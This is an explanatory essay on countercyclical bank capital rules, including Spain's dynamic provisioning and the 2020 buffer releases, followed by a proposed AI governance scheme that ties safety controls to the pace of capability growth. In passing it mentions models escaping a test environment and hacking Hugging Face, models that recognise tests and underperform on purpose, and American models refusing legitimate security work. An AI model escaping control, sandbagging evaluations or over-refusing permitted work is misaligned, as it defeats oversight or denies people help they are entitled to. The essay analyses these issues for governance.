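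The companies also choose what to disclose. If OpenAI used its competitor clause, it would have to announce the change, and outsiders could compare the date with a rival's release. But if its safety group gave more weight to the risk from other developers' models, outsiders might never know.

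## Did the stabilisers adopted for banks work?

Capital that banks had built up before a crisis helped them keep lending when it came. The stabilisers did much less to slow booms, and the United States has never activated the one it designed for that purpose. The table lists the main designs and the fault each was meant to fix. Spain introduced its version in 2000, and the others spread after the 2008 crisis.

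| Stabiliser | Fault it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Risk weights can fall too far in a boom | Requires capital against all assets, whatever their risk weights |
| Output floor | Banks' own models can understate risk | Limits how far the models can reduce risk-weighted assets |
| Capital conservation buffer | Banks keep paying dividends while they lose money | Restricts payouts when a bank's capital falls into a band above the minimum |
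| Stress tests | Banks look healthiest just before a crash | Estimate each bank's losses in an imagined recession |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Banks enter a bust with too little capital to keep lending | Adds a requirement in a credit boom, which authorities remove in a bust |
| Dynamic provisioning | Banks recognise losses only when borrowers get into trouble | Charges part of the losses to profits in good years |

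### Two limits on risk weights

*Are bank capital ratios pro-cyclical?* explains that the leverage ratio shows the largest loss a bank's equity can cover. A bank with a ratio of 3%, the Basel III minimum, becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 3% of their value, no matter how safe its models rated them.

Suppose a bank has 100 in assets and must meet both an 8% risk-weighted requirement and a 3% leverage ratio, with all capital counting towards both. In a boom its average risk weight falls to 30%, so the first rule requires only 2.4 of capital, but the leverage ratio still requires 3. In a recession the average risk weight rises to 50% and the first rule requires 4. The leverage ratio limits the loosening in the boom, so the requirement rises from 3 to 4 rather than from 2.4 to 4, but the bank must still find more capital in the recession. While the leverage ratio is the tighter rule,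 the bank can also swap safe assets for riskier ones without needing more capital, which was the problem with Basel I.

The output floor requires a bank that uses its own models to count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. On the German loans that banks rated with their own models, the average risk weight rose from 43.7% to 50.4% during the 2008 crisis, while the standard method gave a fixed weight of 100%. Had the floor applied then, a bank that held only such loans would have had a risk weight of 72.5% throughout, so the rise in its models' estimates would not have changed its capital requirement. It would also have needed about two-thirds more capital from the start. The Basel Committee agreed the floor only in 2017 and countries are still phasing it in, so no severe recession has tested it.

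### Buffers a bank may dip into

The simplest way to make capital usable is to set part of the requirement above the minimum, with a milder penalty for falling short of it. Under Basel III, a bank needs core capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and the capital conservation buffer adds another 2.5%. A bank that falls below the combined 7% can stay open and keep lending, but it must retain a share of its profit that rises as its capital falls.

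The countercyclical capital buffer widens this band. When the buffer is zero, a bank with a ratio of 7.5% can pay out all its profit. When the buffer is 2.5%, the band extends to 9.5%, and the same bank must retain at least 60% of its profit. If the authorities then release the buffer, the restriction disappears at once.

The minimum capital requirement and the conservation buffer are meant to keep each bank solvent. The countercyclical buffer is meant to let banks as a group keep lending through a crisis without anyone questioning their solvency, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), which describes any restraint on the boom itself as a "positive side benefit". Its designers therefore did not make stopping booms a test of whether the buffer works, though many of its supporters hoped it would do that too.

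Stress tests can also make requirements countercyclical. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used them to set a separate capital buffer of at least 2.5% for each large American bank. Under guidelines it adopted in 2013, the hypothetical recession normally raises unemployment by three to five percentage points, and to at least 10%. If unemployment starts at 4%, it has to rise by six points, so the test is harsher when the economy is doing well. The result still depends on whether officials test for the right risks. Kress and Turk report that in the Federal Reserve's 2020 tests, a quarter of the largest banks would have fallen below their required capital in a double-dip recession, even after regulators had relaxed several rules.

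### A guide that authorities need not follow

The Basel Committee wanted national authorities to start from the same measure of a credit boom. It chose the credit-to-GDP gap, which they calculate in two steps:

credit ratio = private debt ÷ annual output × 100

gap = credit ratio − its long-run trend

Private debt here means what households and non-financial companies owe to any lender, at home or abroad. The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method of drawing a smooth line through a series. The filter gives recent years more weight and uses only the data available at the time. The committee set it to produce a much smoother line than economists use for ordinary business cycles, because credit cycles last longer.

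The gap then gives a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the buffer is 0%.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.
- If the gap is above 10, the buffer is 2.5%.

Suppose a country's private debt is 156% of output and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between the thresholds of 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need another $2.5 billion of capital.

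The committee compared this measure with several others. Property and share prices rose before crises but fell too early, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer before the trouble started. The interest premium on corporate bonds worked well in the run-up to 2008, but in earlier US cycles it would have indicated that the mild recession of 2001 was worse than the banking troubles around 1990. Banks' loan losses did badly because they are low in every good year, whether the expansion is ordinary or dangerous. A rule that raised the buffer whenever losses were low would have required a very high one early in the expansion.

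Even the credit gap sometimes fails, so the committee adopted what economists call guided discretion. Authorities must calculate the guide, publish it regularly and explain their decisions, but they may set the buffer above or below the guide. *Crisis Aftermath* reports that the committee considered a strict rule but rejected it because nobody could be confident that any measure would never "send out false signals".

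Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while a cut takes effect immediately. When one country raises its buffer, other countries must apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans there. Without this rule, a foreign bank could undercut domestic banks because its home regulator had not raised the buffer.

### When the gap points the wrong way

The gap can rise because debt grows or because output falls. Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, argue that authorities who followed the guide mechanically would therefore tend to lower capital requirements when growth is high and raise them when it is low. The buffer could then make capital rules more pro-cyclical.

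The problem can arise in a recession even without new borrowing. Suppose private debt is 150, output is 100 and the trend is 147.

| | Before the recession | After output falls by 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Private debt | 150 | 150 |
| Annual output | 100 | 96 |
| Credit ratio | 150% | 156.25% |
| Gap, with the trend still at 147% | 3 | 9.25 |
| Suggested buffer | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Nobody has borrowed anything more, yet the suggested buffer has risen by two percentage points just as banks start to lose money.

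The Basel Committee had anticipated this, and its guidance tells authorities that it may be wrong to follow the guide when the ratio has risen only because output has fallen. They should also check other evidence, such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to the critics, accepts that many of their points have merit but says that some rest on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose. The buffer is meant to protect banks from the build-up of debt, which takes much longer than an ordinary business cycle, so it need not rise and fall with economic growth. The reply also describes the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

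That is a good reason to use the gap as a warning sign but a poor reason to use it as an automatic trigger, which the committee never proposed. But once officials have to decide when to ignore the guide, the system depends on their judgement and their willingness to act. Repullo and Saurina preferred a fixed rule that would smooth the minimum requirements themselves, which is close to what Gordy and Howells had suggested for Basel II.

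The gap may also reveal a boom too late. If debt outgrows its trend by 2% of output a year, the gap reaches 4 after two years and the guide implies a buffer of 0.6%. Banks get a year's notice, so that is all they would have to hold at the end of the third year, and the median credit boom lasts only three years. If debt outgrew its trend by 5% of output a year, the gap would reach 10 after two years and banks would have the full 2.5% in time. The guide therefore works better in fast booms than in moderate ones. The committee recommended reviewing the buffer at least every quarter, which speeds up decisions, but the data they depend on still arrive late.

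A boom also distorts the measure for years afterwards. The filter includes the boom's high debt when it estimates the trend, which raises the trend. When borrowers then pay down debt, the ratio falls well below that trend, and the next boom can be well advanced before the gap becomes positive.

### Spain's automatic version

Spain had tried a different approach before Basel III. When a bank expects to lose money on a loan, it makes a provision, a charge against its profit. Banks normally make most provisions when particular borrowers get into trouble, so profits look high in a boom and collapse in a bust. In 2000 the Bank of Spain added a dynamic provision, based on the average losses on such borrowers over a whole lending cycle. When a year's losses were below that average, banks paid the difference into a fund, and when losses were above it, they drew on the fund.

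In simplified form, for a bank with 1,000 in loans and average specific losses of 5 a year:

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions for particular borrowers | 1 | 9 |
| Paid into the fund, or drawn from it (−) | 4 | −4 |
| Total charge against profit | 5 | 5 |

The real formula also required a provision for growth in lending and set a ceiling and a floor for the fund. It applied to every bank without anyone having to declare a boom. In 1999, Spain had the lowest ratio of provisions to loans in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By the eve of the crisis it had one of the highest, according to a 2012 draft of Jiménez and colleagues' study of the policy. Between 2007 and 2009, provisions for particular borrowers rose from about 0.05% of credit to more than 0.5%. Total provisions rose much less, from a low of about 0.15% during the boom to about 0.35%, because banks were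 drawing on the fund.

The final version, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, is the best study of a countercyclical requirement over a full boom and bust. It uses several policy changes:

- In 2000, the new rule required much larger provisions from some banks than from others, depending on the kinds of loan they held.
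- In 2005, a revision loosened the requirement slightly for most banks.
- In late 2008 and late 2009, the Bank of Spain cut the floor for the fund from 33% to 10% and then to zero, so banks could draw on more of it.
- In 2012, the government required extra provisions against loans to builders and property companies.

The data came from the Bank of Spain's credit register, which records almost every business loan above €6,000. In the draft, the sample covered more than 100,000 companies and 175 banks each year. Like the study of German banks after Lehman Brothers failed, the paper compared loans to the same company from banks that the rules affected differently. Jiménez and colleagues calculated each bank's cost under the 2000 rule from the loans it held in 1998, before it could have rearranged its lending to avoid the rule.

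Peydró, who co-wrote the study, summarises what happened in each phase in *Macroprudential Policy and Credit Supply* (2016). After 2000, banks that had to make larger provisions cut credit to the same company more than other banks did. But companies borrowed elsewhere. Within three quarters there was no visible fall in the total credit available to them, and the rule had no measurable effect on their size, employment or survival.

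In the crisis, companies could not switch banks as easily, and the funds made a large difference. A company whose banks had entered the crisis with extra funds equal to 1% of their loans received 9 percentage points more credit. Its employment grew by 6 points more, and its chance of survival was one point higher.

The study also helps to separate the effects of building a buffer in advance from those of relaxing a rule in the middle of a crisis. When the Bank of Spain cut the floor, banks that benefited lent more, but only in the quarters around the change. Some of that money went to heavily indebted companies and long-standing customers, which may mean that weak banks were keeping failing borrowers alive to avoid admitting losses. The 2012 tightening hurt companies. For each extra percentage point of provisions that a company's banks had to make, its credit fell by at least 4 points and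 its chance of survival by one point. That effect held even for companies outside construction and property. The timing mattered a great deal, because tightening in the boom had done companies almost no harm.

Two of the four co-authors worked at the Bank of Spain, which designed the policy, but they also report unfavourable results. Banks that had to make larger provisions after 2000 shifted their lending towards more indebted companies that paid higher interest and later defaulted more often. Larger funds also helped banks with many bad loans less, probably because investors already demanded more capital from those banks than the regulator did, as Hanson and colleagues had warned could happen.

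### Why Spain still had a banking crisis

The fund was far too small. Peydró writes that it came to 1.25% of total credit before the crisis and was almost empty by 2011. Taxpayers then had to provide much of the capital to restructure the banks. Arrears peaked in 2013, when borrowers were behind on more than 13% of bank lending to Spanish companies and households. If banks had lost even a third of that money, the loss would have been more than three times the size of the fund.

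Estrada and Saurina (2015) report in *Spanish Boom and Bust* that private debt in Spain rose from 103% of output in 1999 to 214% in 2007. Bank credit to construction and property companies grew by an average of 29% a year, rising from 10% of output to 43%. Spain had joined the euro and could not raise its own interest rates, which were 3.5 percentage points too low for its economy by a common rule of thumb. A modest charge against bank profits was unlikely to stop a boom of that size. Estrada and Saurina conclude that all of a government's policies would have had to push in the same direction. The charge itself was weakened in 2005, three years before the crash, when a revision lowered the ceiling on the fund.

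Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero (2012), in *Dynamic provisioning*, conclude that the system worked more as a buffer than as a way to dampen the boom, because markets disciplined banks only in the downturn. The loan-level results fit that conclusion. The 1.25% fund was useful while it lasted, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a fund of 4% or 5% would have worked differently in the bust. It is unclear whether Spanish banks would have accepted a fund that large in 2004.

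Spain's boom was also concentrated in property, but a general capital requirement applies to all of a bank's lending. Regulators can now use a sectoral buffer, which applies to only one kind of loan. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) suggests that authorities may find a narrower tool easier to use because it has fewer side effects. Switzerland has had a sectoral buffer for home loans since 2013.

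### Lending that moves out of reach

Spanish companies could replace lost credit partly because the provisions did not affect every lender equally. Branches of foreign banks were exempt, and some Spanish banks had to set aside little extra. Switching lenders spared companies any harm during the boom, but it also meant the rule shifted lending between lenders without reducing it overall.

Critics expect the countercyclical buffer to have the same effect, moving lending from banks to investment funds and other firms outside the capital rules. The Basel Committee's partial answer is to count loans from any source as credit. The credit-to-GDP gap then keeps widening even if lending moves to other firms, so banks can't reduce the buffer by sending business elsewhere. The committee says this doesn't punish banks for other firms' loans, because banks suffer in the bust whoever lent the money.

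This keeps the measurement accurate, but only banks have to hold more capital when the gap widens, which if anything strengthens the incentive to lend through other firms. Kress and Turk would extend countercyclical rules to more of the market, for example by making investors who borrow against securities put up more of their own money in good times. Such a rule would apply to the activity whichever firm did it, though someone would still have to enforce it on firms that bank supervisors don't normally inspect.

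Leakage in the boom matters less if the buffer is only meant to keep banks lending in a bust, because a bank that has lost customers to an investment fund still has its extra capital when the fund runs into trouble. But leakage may make the bust larger, so a buffer sized for the banks' own loans could be too small.

### Releasing the buffers in 2020

The pandemic was the first worldwide test of the Basel III buffers. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. It also promised that no increase would take effect for at least two years, so that banks would not hoard capital in case the requirement came back. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. Spain, Italy and the United States had no countercyclical buffer to release because their rates were already zero.

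Supervisors also reminded banks that they could dip into the conservation buffer and other buffers, but hardly any did. Banks were treating the full buffers as part of the minimum they had to hold. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that American banks with little capital above their buffers when the pandemic began cut lending to smaller companies more than banks with plenty did. Researchers at the European Central Bank found a similar pattern in the euro area.

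Banks had reasons to avoid dipping into their buffers. A bank that does so has to limit its dividends and bonuses, which investors may read as a sign of trouble. It also can't be sure how soon supervisors will want the capital rebuilt. When the authorities release a buffer, these deterrents disappear for every bank at once, and no single bank stands out. In its 2026 guidelines, the Basel Committee acknowledges the concern that banks may avoid crossing a buffer threshold in times of stress but be more willing to lend when authorities lower it. The countercyclical buffer is the only one that the Basel rules designate for release.

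The pandemic was a better test of whether banks would use their buffers than of whether the buffers were big enough. Governments guaranteed business loans and paid the wages of millions of workers, so most of the expected defaults never happened. Many supervisors also restricted dividends, which kept capital in the banks regardless of the size of their buffers. Some of the lending in 2020 would have happened without the buffer releases, and it is hard to say how much the releases added.

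### A positive rate in normal times

The pandemic exposed another gap in the design. It was not caused by a credit boom, so a country that had followed the credit guide perfectly might still have had no buffer to release. Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, meaning they keep the buffer above zero even when they see no unusual risk.

Britain had moved first, choosing a normal rate of about 1% in 2016 and raising it to 2% in December 2019. By early 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland had also chosen 2%, Ireland 1.5%, Portugal 0.75% and Greece 0.5%. Australia, South Africa, Spain and the three Baltic states had chosen 1%. Several of these countries were still phasing in their rates, and the list is not complete. The Basel Committee allows but does not require a positive neutral rate.

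A positive rate comes close to combining a high requirement in normal times with a power to lower it in a bust, so regulators rely less on spotting a boom in time. It need not raise the total requirement by the full amount. When the Bank of England doubled its normal rate, it planned to partly offset the increase by reducing other requirements. It wanted to turn some of the capital that banks were afraid to use into capital that the authorities could release.

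Officials still have to restore the rate after a crisis, and there may never seem to be a good time to do it. The Bank of England planned to rebuild its buffer in 2022 while its monetary policy committee was forecasting a recession. *BoE's planned procyclical capital hike bewilders banks* reports that bankers and former regulators questioned the plan and some doubted that the Bank would carry it out. The Bank raised the buffer to 1% that December and 2% the following July. Critics feared that the increase would squeeze lending in a slump, but this went largely untested because the long recession the Bank had forecast didn't happen.

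### The buffer America never used

The Dodd-Frank Act required American regulators to make capital requirements countercyclical. The regulators created a buffer of up to 2.5% for the largest banks, and the Federal Reserve finalised its framework for using it in 2016. The buffer has stayed at zero since. Kress and Turk note that many economists and former regulators urged the Federal Reserve to activate it before the pandemic.

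The Federal Reserve's framework makes a buffer of zero the likely outcome. The Fed says it will activate the buffer when weaknesses in the financial system are "meaningfully above normal", so an official who wants to raise it must first argue that the system is in unusual danger. A positive neutral rate shifts the burden of argument to officials who want a buffer of zero.

An American Banker column proposes scrapping the buffer. It argues that the Federal Reserve could never raise the buffer without upsetting markets, because doing so would signal heightened risk. The buffer also covers only the biggest banks, and risk may build up at smaller ones. The column instead supports a proposal by Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, to raise the minimum level of the stress-test buffer. That would reach more banks, and regulators already use the tool.

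The point about markets is a strong objection to the American framework, but a weaker one to countercyclical buffers in general. The column concedes that European countries have raised theirs, and that some tell the public they are doing so because times are good. A routine rate of 1% or 2% does not signal trouble. Banks also get a year's notice, so an increase need not force them to raise capital in a hurry.

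Quarles's idea could serve the same purpose if the Federal Reserve lowered the minimum again in a bust and said so publicly. If it did not, banks would probably treat the larger stress-test buffer as they treated their other buffers in 2020, and the extra capital would make them safer without helping them to lend. Scrapping the countercyclical buffer while it is at zero would not change any bank's capital requirement, but it would remove a power that the Federal Reserve has never used and might one day need.

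Others would have the buffer adjust automatically instead of leaving the decision to officials. The Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) suggests that the effects of the two new Basel III buffers may be small, and proposes a buffer that falls automatically in recessions. Kress and Turk also want an automatic buffer. The Basel Committee's objection about false signals applies to any such rule, but less to one that only lowers an existing buffer, because a sharp rise in unemployment is much easier to recognise than a dangerous credit boom. If that rule lowered the buffer by mistake, banks would briefly hold less than they needed, while a rule that has to detect booms can leave them with no buffer if it misses one.

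## Could AI safety requirements be tied to the pace of development?

The countercyclical buffer is meant to make banks hold more capital when debt outgrows the economy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an AI counterpart, under which frontier developers would face stricter controls when the industry's models were advancing unusually fast. The scheme is untested and its thresholds are only illustrative, but the paper specifies what a regulator would have to measure.

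The scheme covers models that developers use internally. Mehta starts there because companies often use their strongest models this way before releasing them, while most existing rules apply only on release. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would alert specialist teams with plans written in advance. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive the reports and CAISI could assess them, though neither has the legal power to demand them. Mehta also borrows public disclosure from bank rules, along with emergency shutdown plans modelled on the "living wills" that large banks write for their own failure. The closest counterpart to a capital requirement is a set of "safety buffers", which depend on three measures of each model.

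### Three measures of a model

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) is a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

ECAR = C × A × R

- C is the effective computing power that went into training the model.
- A is its autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far.
- R is its reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

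Because the formula multiplies these factors, a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores almost zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum value of R for highly capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. The minimum matters because the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were in a test environment until they escaped.

Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) adds up the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

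CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The weight for independence is at most 1. The weight for access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it slightly, 0.4 for those who can only query it but at a higher rate than usual, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. Outside testers often get less access than employees, so a simple count of hours would exaggerate how thoroughly they had tested the model.

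The alignment robustness score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. It would combine results from a standing set of tests, but Mehta gives no exact formula.

A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS would each raise a model's buffer. The buffer is a set of controls on the model's use, such as isolating it from networks, restricting its tools, limiting how fast its use can spread, and requiring audits and independent tests. Developers whose failure could affect the whole industry would face stricter requirements for all their models, just as the largest banks face stricter rules.

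### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, a hypothetical research agent used by about 400 researchers at a large developer. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. It has many tools and can work on long tasks but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only employees use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other products, so its reach is 0.15.

ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

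The developer has disclosed only some of the details, so the true autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and the true reach as high as 0.25. Mehta would use those upper figures:

ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because its developer was not open enough.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
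| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The developer's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to make up the difference, while the national institute could do it in 412 if it had full access. This gives developers a good reason to open their models to outsiders, but they could still meet the requirement with about 3,330 hours of testing by employees alone. A separate minimum for outside testing would prevent this more directly than Mehta's suggestion, which is to discount hours that testers spend on weaknesses others have already explored.

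Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable on long tasks. The developer would have to cut off the model's access to the pipeline until an independent audit, let it send data only to approved destinations, and give it no new users or tools. Independent testers would then examine the model before any reassessment, and this testing would also add to its weighted hours.

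### Measuring a surge across the industry

To make the buffers countercyclical, Mehta adds a Capability Surge Index, which tracks the recent growth in the combined ECAR of frontier models at the largest developers. In its simplest form:

surge = increase in combined ECAR ÷ combined ECAR at the start of the period

The period would last a few weeks to a few quarters. Regulators would also look at how fast scores were rising on standard tests of AI agents and whether models had crossed danger levels stated in advance.

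Officials would use the index as bank regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap. They would publish it and explain their decisions but would not have to follow it. Mehta accepts that the index can't distinguish a dangerous race from healthy progress, but replies that the credit gap can't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth in lending either. The index is meant to make officials justify their decisions against a common figure.

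A more serious flaw is that the index measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. The most autonomous system always scores 1, however autonomous it is. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, every value of A would stay the same and ECAR would not reflect the change. The other inputs might reflect it, but they would not correct individual models' scores.

Suppose a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. The upper estimate of Model X's autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.425, and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the strictest tier, although it is no safer than before. The scale moves with the industry, which Mehta considers an advantage, but this loosens the requirement during a boom, much as Basel II did when banks' risk estimates fell. A fixed scale for autonomy and reach would avoid this.

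### Where the comparison with banking breaks

An auditor can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet. If the bank has overvalued its loans, the error eventually shows up when borrowers don't pay. AI developers have no equivalent balance sheet for capability or safety. ECAR multiplies an estimate of computing power by two judgements, and the result doesn't have to match any other figure.

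Bank capital also pays for losses. Testing can make an accident less likely, but it doesn't provide money to cover the damage. A government could require AI developers to set aside money for harm they might cause. That money could compensate victims of a fraud or a hack, but it would be little use after a catastrophe.

A bank's lenders can charge more or withdraw their money when the bank looks risky. Mehta points out that no market continuously prices an AI developer's risk in this way. Anthropic has had a share price since November 19, but shareholders care mainly about profits, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

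Banks get up to a year's notice of a higher capital buffer, but Mehta expects surges in AI capability to last only weeks or quarters. A regulator would therefore need controls that a developer can apply within days, such as removing a model's access to a tool. Recruiting qualified testers takes longer, so they would have to be available before a surge began.

Finally, when buffers fail in a financial crisis, a central bank can act as lender of last resort to banks that have run short of cash. Mehta sees no equivalent for an AI system that has escaped control, so AI safety has to rely more on prevention.

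Mehta acknowledges that without these conditions, the scheme could look rigorous while giving false assurance. He replies that it has the same purpose as bank rules but takes a different form, and that pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone relied on them. In one exercise, an insider would try to steal a model, and observers would time the response. Such an exercise could show whether the reporting system works, but not whether models with a high ECAR cause more harm.

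### Tightening after an incident

Regulators release a bank's buffer in a bust because a strict requirement can deepen the credit squeeze and so add to banks' losses. If strict AI rules could similarly worsen the harm from an incident, regulators would have a reason to relax them after one.

A few weaker effects could work in that direction. When American models refuse to help with security work, defenders may turn to models with fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did in July. If reporting an incident brings stricter rules, companies may stop reporting, which would keep others from learning from their mistakes. Restrictions on a careful developer could help a careless one catch up. Mehta also worries that strict rules could push research out of regulators' sight.

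But regulators could reduce these effects by, for example, giving trusted defenders wider access and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Capital requirements turn a bank's losses into a much larger cut in lending, but no similar multiplier connects stricter AI safeguards to further incidents. An AI regulator therefore has good reason to copy the part of the bank buffer that tightens in a boom, but much less reason to copy the part that loosens in a bust.

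### When progress slows

Mehta would relax the controls during calmer periods, even though models would be no less capable than before. A table with invented figures compares this pace rule with a fixed capability threshold. The pace rule is strict when capability grows by more than 50% in a year, and the threshold applies once capability reaches 300.

| Year | Capability | Growth over the year | Pace rule | Fixed threshold |
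|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | Not yet in force |
| 2 | 200 | 100% | Strict | Not yet in force |
| 3 | 400 | 100% | Strict | In force |
| 4 | 500 | 25% | Relaxed | In force |
| 5 | 550 | 10% | Relaxed | In force |

The pace rule acts a year earlier but relaxes when models are most capable. The result also depends on what growth rate regulators treat as normal. If they compared growth with its own trend, as they do for credit, several years of doubling would make doubling look normal, and the buffer could fall to zero.

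Company frameworks mostly rely on fixed thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in its original 2024 review used thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with technical tests. This would also tie requirements to how dangerous a model is, regardless of how quickly it was developed. As models improve, such rules can only tighten unless someone rewrites them, as Anthropic did when its models approached its threshold for automated research.

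Mehta's main argument for relaxing requirements is that rules that visibly ease in calm periods are more likely to survive politically than rules that only tighten. It is also harder for a developer to stop just short of a threshold that moves.

A better argument for relaxing some controls is that testers have little time to understand each model when progress is fast, but can catch up when it slows. Rules that give them time, such as limits on how fast a developer extends a model's use, could then be relaxed. Safeguards against a particular danger should stay, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when progress has stalled. Mehta's scheme partly accounts for this, since crossing a stated danger level can tighten controls immediately, whatever the recent pace of progress.

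### What an outside evaluator could measure

Any rule tied to the pace of development needs someone to measure that pace. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

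They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure varied with the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of a general capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
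| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

An evaluator with inside access could therefore tell that progress had probably sped up, but not precisely enough to run a finely graded rule. Suppose a buffer began at 1.5 times the normal pace and reached its maximum at 2.5. The main estimate would imply 40% of the full buffer, but the 95% interval runs from no buffer to the full buffer. METR also spent eleven weeks on one company, whereas Mehta's index would need regular figures from every large developer. The task may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities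 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The public also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

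Outsiders can't recalculate METR's estimate the way anyone can recalculate a country's credit gap from published statistics. A regulator with legal powers could see more, as bank supervisors do, but it would still struggle to publish a convincing index, because to check it outsiders would need the details that developers most want to keep from their rivals.

### Gaming the measures and hiding progress

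Anthropic's framework already has a threshold based on pace, which version 3.0 set at two years of progress in one year. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, but it used a later baseline than version 3.0 did, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

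METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. When the evidence is compatible with figures on both sides of a threshold, a company can honestly choose the lower one, and it has a reason to.

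Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important of seven ways the scheme could fail. A developer might rate its model's autonomy at 0.55 instead of 0.70, just as banks chose favourable assumptions to lower their risk weights. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which would act like the output floor on banks' models. Developers would publish the standard score beside their own, and outside auditors could check both, with penalties for serious misreporting. Developers couldn't avoid a high ECAR by skipping tests, because too little testing raises the buffer.

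If the regulator uses its upper estimate when information is missing, some developers have a reason to disclose more. Model X would leave the strictest tier if its developer could prove that its autonomy and reach were 0.70 and 0.15. But a developer whose true figures were higher than the regulator's upper estimates would be better off not disclosing them.

The robustness score may be the hardest to protect. A developer could train its model on the test questions. A model, unlike a bank loan, can also behave differently when it is being rated, and Mehta cites research in which models recognised a test and deliberately underperformed. Secret tests that change often would help, but they would make scores harder to compare from year to year, and any rule based on pace depends on that comparison.

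Stricter controls after a milestone could also encourage developers to rush past it or hide their progress. Mehta proposes tightening controls gradually based on recent averages and letting developers help set the thresholds, backed by strong audits. Gradual increases reduce the benefit of hiding any one result, but a developer still gains by consistently underreporting. Developers' input might make the thresholds more accurate, or it might just make them more lenient.

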